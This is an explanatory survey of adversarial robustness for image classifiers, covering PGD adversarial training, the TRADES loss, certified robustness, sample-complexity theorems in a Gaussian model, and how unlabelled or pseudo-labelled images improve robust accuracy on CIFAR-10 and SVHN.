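# Pretraining, unlabelled data and randomized smoothing as sources of adversarial robustness

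## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to predict correctly when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Today these classifiers are nearly always neural networks. An adversarial example is an input to which an attacker has made small changes that cause the classifier to get it wrong, although it usually looks the same to a person. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, and nobody has removed it. The main defence is to train on attacked images. Much of the later progress came from adding more data to that training, including images without labels and images generated by another model. Another line of work, randomized smoothing, aims to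 prove mathematically that small changes cannot alter a prediction.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of new digits correctly. A simple one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%, which is worse than guessing among the ten digits.

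### Threat models and norms

Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on the threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make to the input and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or prepares the attack on a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the target.

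A classifier's measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. Mądry and colleagues trained a defended network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%. Its empirical robust accuracy, the share still correct under the attack tried, was 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself. This rose to 64.2% when the attacker prepared the same attack on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when the copy had no defence. Running only the last test would have made the network seem almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered images.

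The allowed changes need a measure of size. Write the image as a list of numbers $x$ and the change as $\delta$. Two norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The first, l-infinity, is the largest change to any one pixel value. The second, l2, is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat, horse and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The most common threat model allows an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255, meaning that an attacker can change all of these numbers at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the range.

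The usual l2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Moving every value by 8/255, as the l-infinity limit allows, gives an l2 change of 1.74, more than three times that limit. But an l2 attacker could shift a single value by 0.5, which the l-infinity limit forbids. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and radius. The radius also has to be small for the figure to make sense because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can shift every value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniform grey.

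### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small on average over images $x$ with labels $y$. The loss is a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the right label. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the attacker has done the worst that the threat model allows. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes and $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of the data, Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

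$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no allowed change to a typical image would fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed set.

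Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it. For an l-infinity limit of 8/255 it runs as follows:

1. Start from the image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, holding the weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the loss rises.
4. Wherever the total change from the original now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255. Cut back any value that has left the valid pixel range too. This is the projection.
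5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The older fast gradient sign method, which produced the 6.4% figure above, takes a single step as large as the limit allows.

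For each batch of images, the trainer then runs PGD against the current network and updates the weights using the attacked images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update is in a descent direction for the outer problem if the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the theorem motivates the method more than it proves that it works. In practice, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

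PGD also appears to find nearly the worst case available to this type of attack. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better. The experiment does not rule out rare, much worse points that gradients do not lead to.

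On CIFAR-10 they trained against PGD with seven steps of 2 levels each and tested with up to twenty steps. Empirical robust accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images, about eight points higher than with adversarial training. Adversarial training also needed a large network, because small ones trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image. It is also slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training iteration with the now common ten-step attack takes nine times as long as a regular one.

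### The TRADES loss

Those eight lost points raise the question of whether accuracy and robustness conflict. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy case in which they do. Let the input be a number between 0 and 1, and let the correct label flip each time the number grows by $\epsilon$. The perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a flip, so an attacker who can change the input by up to $\epsilon$ can always fool it. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked, which makes it the more robust of the two.

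Their general analysis splits the robust error into two parts, the ordinary error and a boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. The training loss they built from this, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\Big].$$

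Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. The first term is the standard loss. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes predictions that change near the input. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$.) Many later versions measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another; *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses this form. PGD again finds the maximum, but it has to start from a slightly shifted copy of the image, because at $x'=x$ the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

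Raising $\beta$ trades one accuracy for the other. Zhang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a limit of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increase adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by about 4. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by another 5. A larger network with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under a twenty-step attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. In the same comparison, an older defence that penalized the gradients of the loss had 95.34% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

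### Learning from other data

The penalty in TRADES compares one prediction with another and does not use the true label $y$. Zhang and colleagues noted that unlabelled images could therefore help to estimate the penalty. Such images are plentiful, and labelling them usually takes human effort.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on labelled and unlabelled data together. A common method is to train a model on the labelled images first, then use it to label the rest. These labels, called pseudo-labels, may be wrong, but the rest of training can treat them as if a person had supplied them. The loss in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* follows this method, using the true labels for the labelled images and targets from a model produced by ordinary training for the unlabelled ones.

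Pretraining means first training a network on a large general dataset, whose classes may be unrelated to the final task. The network is then trained on the task itself, which is called fine-tuning. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) starts its largest classifiers from published pretrained weights and then applies adversarial training.

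### Measured and proved robustness

Empirical robust accuracy can only err on the optimistic side. An attack that fails on an image leaves open that a better attack would succeed, as the fall from 56.1% to 45.8% for a single network showed. Certified accuracy approaches the true figure from below. It is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which there is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. For the same classifier and threat model, then,

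$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust} \;\le\; \text{standard accuracy}.$$

Randomized smoothing is one way to prove robustness. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on each copy. The most frequent answer is the prediction of a new, smoothed classifier. The larger the share of copies that get this answer, the larger the l2 radius around the input within which the prediction provably stays the same.

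Researchers who choose and tune the attacks on their own defence tend to overestimate its empirical robustness, so the field needed a common test. AutoAttack provides one by running four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them. Two are refinements of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximize different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by this test. According to Huang and colleagues, it excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimization loop at prediction time, because attacks tailored to such defences often break them.

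Two other datasets are often used alongside CIFAR-10. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains small colour photographs of digits from house numbers, and is easier to classify than CIFAR-10. ImageNet is much larger, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its usual l-infinity limit is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary classifiers for the same data. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.50%. The most robust model has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. It is therefore wrong on about a quarter of the test images when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

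There is some reason to doubt the last percentage point or two of that record, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set in *MeanSparse* (2024). They took an existing model at 73.71% and, after training, inserted an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. They acknowledge that this hides gradients from an attacker, and that an attack designed around the operation lowers the figure slightly, though it remains above 73.71%. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reached 74.97% by adversarial training alone, on a mixture of real and generated images, with a better standard accuracy of 95.76%. Wang, in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), reports 76.4%, but used an evaluation protocol designed for that paper's own defence instead of the standard AutoAttack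 test, so the figure is not directly comparable with the others. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still gives 74% as the state of the art. About 75% is a fair estimate of the current best result.

Accuracy of 100% on attacked images is also the wrong target. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that roughly 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their original label. For example, an image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. Human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, about 15 points above the best classifiers.

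## Why might robustness need more data, and why could that data lack labels?

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 45.8% of attacked test images correctly. On its training images, its accuracy was 100% with or without the attack, according to *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019). Its robustness therefore did not fully carry over to new images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues found the same pattern in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), and suspected that a dataset large enough for standard accuracy might be too small for robustness. They tested this idea on an artificial problem simple enough for exact proofs.

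### The Gaussian model

The problem has two equally common classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input is a list of $d$ numbers. The first class has mean $\mu$, the second has mean $-\mu$, and each number also carries independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The classes form two round clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin. The attacker can shift each coordinate of a point by up to $\epsilon$, which is an l-infinity perturbation.

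The learner uses a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$ for some list of weights $\theta$. The best weights are $\mu$ itself, and a simple way to estimate them is to flip the sign of every example from the second class and take the average:

$$\hat\theta_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restated the model with a convenient scaling:

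$$\|\mu\|_2^2 = d, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sqrt{n_0 d}, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < \tfrac12.$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of labelled examples enough for modest standard accuracy. A typical entry of $\mu$ has size 1, so an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.25$ can move an input a quarter of the way from its class mean to the origin. The noise in each entry is much larger than 1, so a single entry gives almost no information about the class, though many entries together identify it almost perfectly.

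Both error rates have exact formulas. With $Q(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$,

$$\text{standard error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2} - \frac{\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right),$$

where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The first fraction is the classifier's margin, measured in standard deviations of noise. The best attack shifts every entry by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, and the second fraction is the margin this removes. It can be as large as $\epsilon(d/n_0)^{1/4}$, which grows with the dimension. A margin of 1 already gives a standard error of 16%, but it offers no protection from an attacker who can subtract 50.

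### How many labels robustness takes

Carmon and colleagues proved that $n_0$ labelled examples bring the average standard error of $\hat\theta_n$ down to one third or less. The average robust error falls to 0.1% or less once

$$n \ge 4\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

Another learning method might conceivably need far fewer. The main theorem of Schmidt and colleagues limits that hope. In the restated scaling, if

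$$n \le \frac{n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d},$$

then every learning method, linear or not, has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. That is practically the error of a classifier that gives every input the same label.

In the proof, each entry of $\mu$ comes from a standard Gaussian. When examples are few and noisy, the learner's best estimate of every entry stays close to zero. If all $d$ estimates are smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can cancel them all, and the altered input gives the learner no usable information about its class. The attacker can do this with one fixed shift for each class, without knowing the classifier.

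The two bounds differ by a constant and a factor of $\log d$. Together they imply that robustness needs roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many labels as standard accuracy. This factor, the sample-complexity gap, grows without limit as the dimension $d$ rises.

### Why labels matter less for robustness

The analysis behind TRADES split robust error into ordinary errors and correct predictions that an allowed change to the input can overturn. Checking whether a prediction changes takes no label, so unlabelled data can help reduce the second kind of error. That kind makes up most of the robust error for the network of Mądry and colleagues, accounting for 41.5 points of the 54.2% total, while ordinary errors account for the other 12.7.

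*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) turned this split into a bound that holds for any data distribution. In this bound, labelled data controls the ordinary error, and unlabelled data can make predictions more stable. The bound does not specify how many unlabelled inputs are enough, but that number can be calculated in the Gaussian model.

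### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Carmon and colleagues analysed the following procedure:

1. Average $n_0$ labelled examples to get an intermediate classifier.
2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels $\tilde y_i$ to $\tilde n$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_i$.
3. Average the pseudo-labelled inputs to get the final classifier, $\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i \tilde x_i$.

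They proved that the expected robust error is at most 0.1% when

$$\tilde n \ge 288\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the number of labelled examples that averaging needed before, but now only $n_0$ of the examples have labels.

It may seem odd that an intermediate classifier that is wrong up to a third of the time can teach a nearly perfect one. An input with a correct pseudo-label adds $\mu$ plus noise to the sum, and an input with a wrong one adds $-\mu$ plus noise. The final weights are therefore

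$$\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \gamma\mu + \text{average noise},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If two thirds are correct, $\gamma$ is one third. The noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows, while $\gamma\mu$ stays the same size. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, and $\gamma\mu$ points in the same direction as $\mu$.

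The proof has to account for each pseudo-label depending partly on the noise in its own input, which could keep that noise from averaging out. This dependence exists only along the direction of the intermediate classifier. In the other $d-1$ directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out as usual.

### A worked example

Take $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $n_0 = 10$, and compare two dimensions. The logarithm is the natural one.

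| | $d = 10^{11}$ | $d = 10^{7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sufficient for modest standard accuracy | 10 | 10 |
| Labels up to which no method is robust | 308 | 4.8 |
| Labels sufficient for robustness by averaging | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| Unlabelled inputs sufficient for self-training with 10 labels | 18,000,000 | 180,000 |

In the larger dimension, every method fails with 308 or fewer labelled examples and no other data, but self-training succeeds with 10 labels and 18 million unlabelled inputs.

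The figure of 18 million is very conservative. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1,000, and the error formulas give the intermediate classifier a margin of about 1. It therefore classifies 84% of unaltered inputs correctly, so $\gamma$ is about 0.68. The attacker can subtract about 63 from that margin, so the classifier fails on almost every attacked input. For the later stages, the formulas show that averaging needs about 46,000 inputs with true labels, or about 98,000 with pseudo-labels, to reach a robust error of 0.1%. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore roughly double the amount of data needed. The constants in the theorems suggest a factor of 72, mainly because the proof allows for $\gamma$ as low as one sixth.

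In the smaller dimension, the lower bound is 4.8 labels, fewer than the 10 already needed for modest standard accuracy, so the theorem no longer shows that robustness needs more labels. Averaging 10 labelled examples still fails on nearly every attacked input, but the theorem does not rule out another method that succeeds with 10. At these settings, the lower bound exceeds 10 only above about 50 million dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and at that size the bound stays below $n_0$ for every $\epsilon$ and $n_0$ that the model permits. Carmon and colleagues proved the upper bounds only for values of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ above some constant, which they did not calculate.

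### Three parallel results

Three other groups reached similar conclusions independently in 2019. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, also analysed self-training in the Gaussian model. They set the noise low enough for one labelled example to give good standard accuracy, then proved that adding a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs reduces the robust error to 1%. Schmidt and colleagues had needed a number of examples of the same order, all of them labelled.

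Zhai and colleagues analysed the Gaussian model without using pseudo-labels. Their method finds the direction along which the unlabelled inputs spread out most, which is close to the line through the two class means. One labelled example is then enough to determine which end belongs to which class. Labels therefore contribute little in this model, because the method can locate the two clouds from the inputs alone. But the proof requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to $d$, compared with $\sqrt d$ for self-training.

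*Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) gives a guarantee without assuming Gaussian classes. Its attacker can shift the whole distribution of the data by a limited amount, and its learner gives each unlabelled input a weighted mixture of labels instead of a single one. The guarantee holds only if the labelled share of the data exceeds a minimum, which depends on how closely the inputs are related to the labels and on whether the family of classifiers can express that relation. When the relation is strong, few labels are enough. When there is none, unlabelled data can make the classifier worse, and the minimum rises towards 100% unless the learner assumes unfavourable labels for the unlabelled inputs, which weakens the guarantee.

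### Unlabelled data from the wrong source

The Gaussian theorems for self-training assume that the unlabelled inputs come from the same two classes as the labelled ones. Images collected from the web will include many that belong to neither. Carmon and colleagues modelled this by letting only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs be relevant and making the rest pure noise around the origin. The sufficient number of unlabelled inputs becomes

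$$\tilde n \ge \frac{288}{\alpha^2}\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

An irrelevant input is equally likely to get either pseudo-label, so it adds noise to the average and no signal. In the example with $d=10^{11}$, a relevant share of one half raises the requirement from 18 million to 72 million inputs, of which 36 million are relevant. A share of one tenth raises it to 1.8 billion, of which 180 million are relevant. Carmon and colleagues also proved that this self-training procedure can fail when the number of inputs is below a smaller constant times the same expression, so its requirement does grow as $1/\alpha^2$. A method that filtered out the irrelevant inputs first might avoid this growth.

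Unlabelled inputs may also come from the right classes but under different conditions, such as other lighting or backgrounds. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how far each class mean moves between the two sources, as a fraction of the distance between the two unlabelled class means. If this fraction is below some constant no larger than one quarter, self-training still works with about as many inputs as before, up to a logarithmic factor. If it is one half or more, self-training can end with a robust error of at least 49%, which is little or no better than guessing. A distant source can still help if the same few input entries distinguish the classes in both sources. The learner can find those entries in the unlabelled data and ignore the rest, so the number of labels it needs depends on the number of those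 entries instead of on $d$.

*Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, by Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023), considers a learner who already has a fair number of labels, $m$, and whose classes may overlap. The method penalizes decision boundaries that pass through regions where unlabelled inputs are dense. Its guarantee is better than the usual one for labelled data alone when the number of unlabelled inputs is at least of order $m^2/d$ and the shift between the sources is at most of order $d/m$. Doubling the labels therefore quadruples the unlabelled data required and halves the permitted shift, because a learner with more labels gains less from imperfect extra data.

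In a simulation with 200 dimensions, training on 10 labelled examples gave 59% accuracy. Adding 10,000 unlabelled inputs raised this to 82%, or to 81% when the class means of the unlabelled inputs were shifted by half the length of $\mu$. With 10,000 labelled examples, accuracy was 83%. These are standard accuracies, so they support the part of the theory about learning from few labels but do not test the part about robustness.

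### Beyond Gaussian classes

Carmon and colleagues ended by asking whether enough unlabelled data always closes the gap between standard and robust learning. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) showed that the answer depends on whether the family of classifiers contains one with no robust error. Their result makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

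The VC dimension measures the richness of a family of classifiers as the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Attias and colleagues used a stricter count, $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$, in which a classifier must also give the same answer across all the allowed changes to each point. If the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, a semi-supervised learner needs a number of labels roughly proportional to $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$. A learner that uses only labelled data can need far more. For any $k$, there is a family for which it needs at least of order $k$ labels, while a semi-supervised learner needs of order $k$ unlabelled inputs and a number of labels that does not grow with $k$.

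The algorithm resembles self-training. It first learns from the labelled data, counting a classifier as wrong on any point where an allowed change to the input would alter its answer. It then pseudo-labels the unlabelled inputs and passes them to a robust supervised learner. It needs about as much data in total as supervised learning would, but only a small part of that data needs labels.

If even the best classifier in the family has some robust error $\eta$, however, the algorithm guarantees only an error slightly above $3\eta$. If $\eta$ is 20%, that is just over 60%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. Getting close to $\eta$ can take as many labels as the known lower bound for supervised learning, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. So unlabelled data does not, in general, remove the need for those labels. CIFAR-10 is probably an example of this harder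 case, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original label.

### From the toy model to neural networks

The gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every entry is either $+1$ or $-1$, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for standard accuracy, but rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes the attack and removes the gap. On MNIST itself, similar rounding greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. Photographs have no such simple fix, but the example shows that a gap proved for one distribution need not exist for another, even if both are equally easy to learn without an attacker.

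A more serious difference is that accurate neural networks are not automatically robust. In the Gaussian model, a classifier with a large enough margin on unaltered inputs is also robust, so self-training works without adversarial training. But when Carmon and colleagues applied ordinary self-training to CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, the network reached 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. For images, they had to replace the last step of self-training with robust training, and the theorem does not cover that combination.

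Mistaken pseudo-labels may also do more harm in practice than in the model. In the model, all inputs of a class share one mean, so mistakes weaken the signal without changing its direction. A real image classifier may consistently mislabel one recognizable kind of picture, such as cats photographed outdoors, and a second network trained on its labels could learn the same mistake.

More data might also reduce the loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training. In Zhang and colleagues' toy case, this loss was unavoidable because the attacker could always reach an input with a different correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues built a toy case in which the perfect predictor is also robust. The predictor's graph is a staircase, and nearly all the data lies at the middle of the steps, where a straight line fits just as well. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds the line and predicts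 well, while robust training has to build flat steps around the few points it has seen and predicts badly between them. With many more examples this disadvantage disappears, and adding 1,000 unlabelled points with pseudo-labels removed most of it. In their experiments on parts of CIFAR-10, the loss of standard accuracy also shrank as the training set grew, and they extrapolated that enough data would eliminate it. Later results support this only in part. Even with generated images added to its training data, Wu and colleagues' robust model has a standard accuracy nearly four points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

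## How much does unlabelled data improve robustness in practice?

The theorems for the Gaussian model do not cover neural networks, which need adversarial training to become robust at all, so experiments have to test whether pseudo-labelled images help that training. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set and gained about seven points of empirical robust accuracy. Later experiments support a gain of roughly that size, although it depends on which images are added and how strong the attack is.

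### Robust self-training

The method of Carmon and colleagues, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images. On CIFAR-10, this network reached a standard accuracy of 96.0%.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$ to every unlabelled image $\tilde x_i$.
3. Train a second network on all the images with a robust loss, giving the pseudo-labelled images a weight $w$.

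The last step minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} R_\theta(x, y) \;+\; w \sum_{\text{pseudo-labelled}} R_\theta(\tilde x, \tilde y),$$

where $R_\theta$ is the TRADES loss with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 6. The first network does not have to be robust, because it only labels images that nobody has attacked. Ordinary training suits it better, since adversarially trained networks of the time classified only about 85% to 87% of unaltered images correctly and would have made more labelling mistakes.

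The weight $w$ accounts for pseudo-labels being less reliable than true labels and some of the extra images being irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues set it to 0.1 by filling each training batch with 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled images. Over the whole run, the network trained on each labelled image about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled image about 10 times.

### Where the images came from

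The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose creators entered tens of thousands of nouns into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labelled subset of this collection. Most of the remaining images show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the search terms are unreliable labels.

Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to pick out suitable images, with eleven classes: the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. They used a million random images from the collection as examples of the eleventh class. The network could tell CIFAR-10 images from others 93.8% of the time. They then removed every image that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65.8 million candidates, and kept the 50,000 that the network assigned to each class most confidently. They estimated that 90% to 95% of the selected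 images were relevant, though many of those selected as frogs or deer showed something else.

Removing near-copies of the test images matters because a network trained on them will look more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues used the same collection, and their robust accuracies were 0.5 to 2 points higher when they had removed only exact copies.

The collection's creators withdrew it permanently after the researchers Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found in mid-2020 that it contained racist and misogynistic labels and offensive images. In an apology quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), the creators explained that the 80 million images were too many and too small to check by hand, and asked researchers to delete their copies. The selected subset of 500,000 images was still in use in 2025, when Ghosh, Xu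 and Zhang trained on it in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the accuracies that Carmon and colleagues reported for an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Extra unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
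| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Robust self-training improved on TRADES by 7.1 points in robust accuracy and 4.8 points in standard accuracy. The rise in both fits Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy partly because it has too little data.

The comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the TRADES network was larger. When Carmon and colleagues trained their own network with TRADES on the labelled images alone, it reached 54.1% only because they stopped training at its best point. Without unlabelled images, robust accuracy on new images began to fall late in training while standard accuracy kept rising. This is overfitting, in which a network improves on its training images but gets worse on others. They saw no such fall when they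 added the unlabelled images.

### The SVHN control

The true labels of the extra CIFAR-10 images are unknown, so the experiment cannot show how much worse pseudo-labels are than true labels. SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, allows a direct test because its 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier additional images are all labelled. Carmon and colleagues trained one network on the core set alone, one on both sets with pseudo-labels replacing the additional set's true labels, and one on both sets with all the true labels.

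| Training data | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 without labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The additional images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points without their labels and by 11.1 points with them, so the images alone provided about 96% of the gain.

These conditions were favourable. The additional images all belonged to the ten digit classes, and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The l-infinity limit was 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, training gave weak and inconsistent results, and accuracy was still falling after 1,000 steps of the attack, so a figure for that limit would have been unreliable.

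### Unsupervised Adversarial Training

Uesato and colleagues developed a very similar method at the same time and tested it with far fewer labels. Their method, Unsupervised Adversarial Training, has three versions, which differ in what the network is trained to predict for an attacked copy $\tilde x'$ of an unlabelled image $\tilde x$.

With fixed targets, the network should predict the pseudo-label from a separately trained ordinary network. This is robust self-training with the loss of Mądry and colleagues instead of TRADES. With online targets, there are no pseudo-labels. The network should give the attacked copy the same class probabilities as it currently gives the unaltered image, so training minimizes

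$$\max_{\|\tilde x'-\tilde x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(\tilde x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x')\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as constant. The third version, UAT++, adds the two losses together and worked best.

For the main experiment, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed them from 32,000 others. Training on the 4,000 labelled images alone gave a robust accuracy of 32.5%. UAT++ with the unlabelled images reached 54.1%, and training on all 36,000 images with true labels reached 55.5%. They report a gain of 21.7 points and more than 95% of the improvement that labels would have brought, though their rounded figures give about 94%. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels and a perturbation limit of 0.01, the corresponding accuracies were 66.0%, 84.4% and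 86.2%, so the unlabelled images gave about 91% of the improvement.

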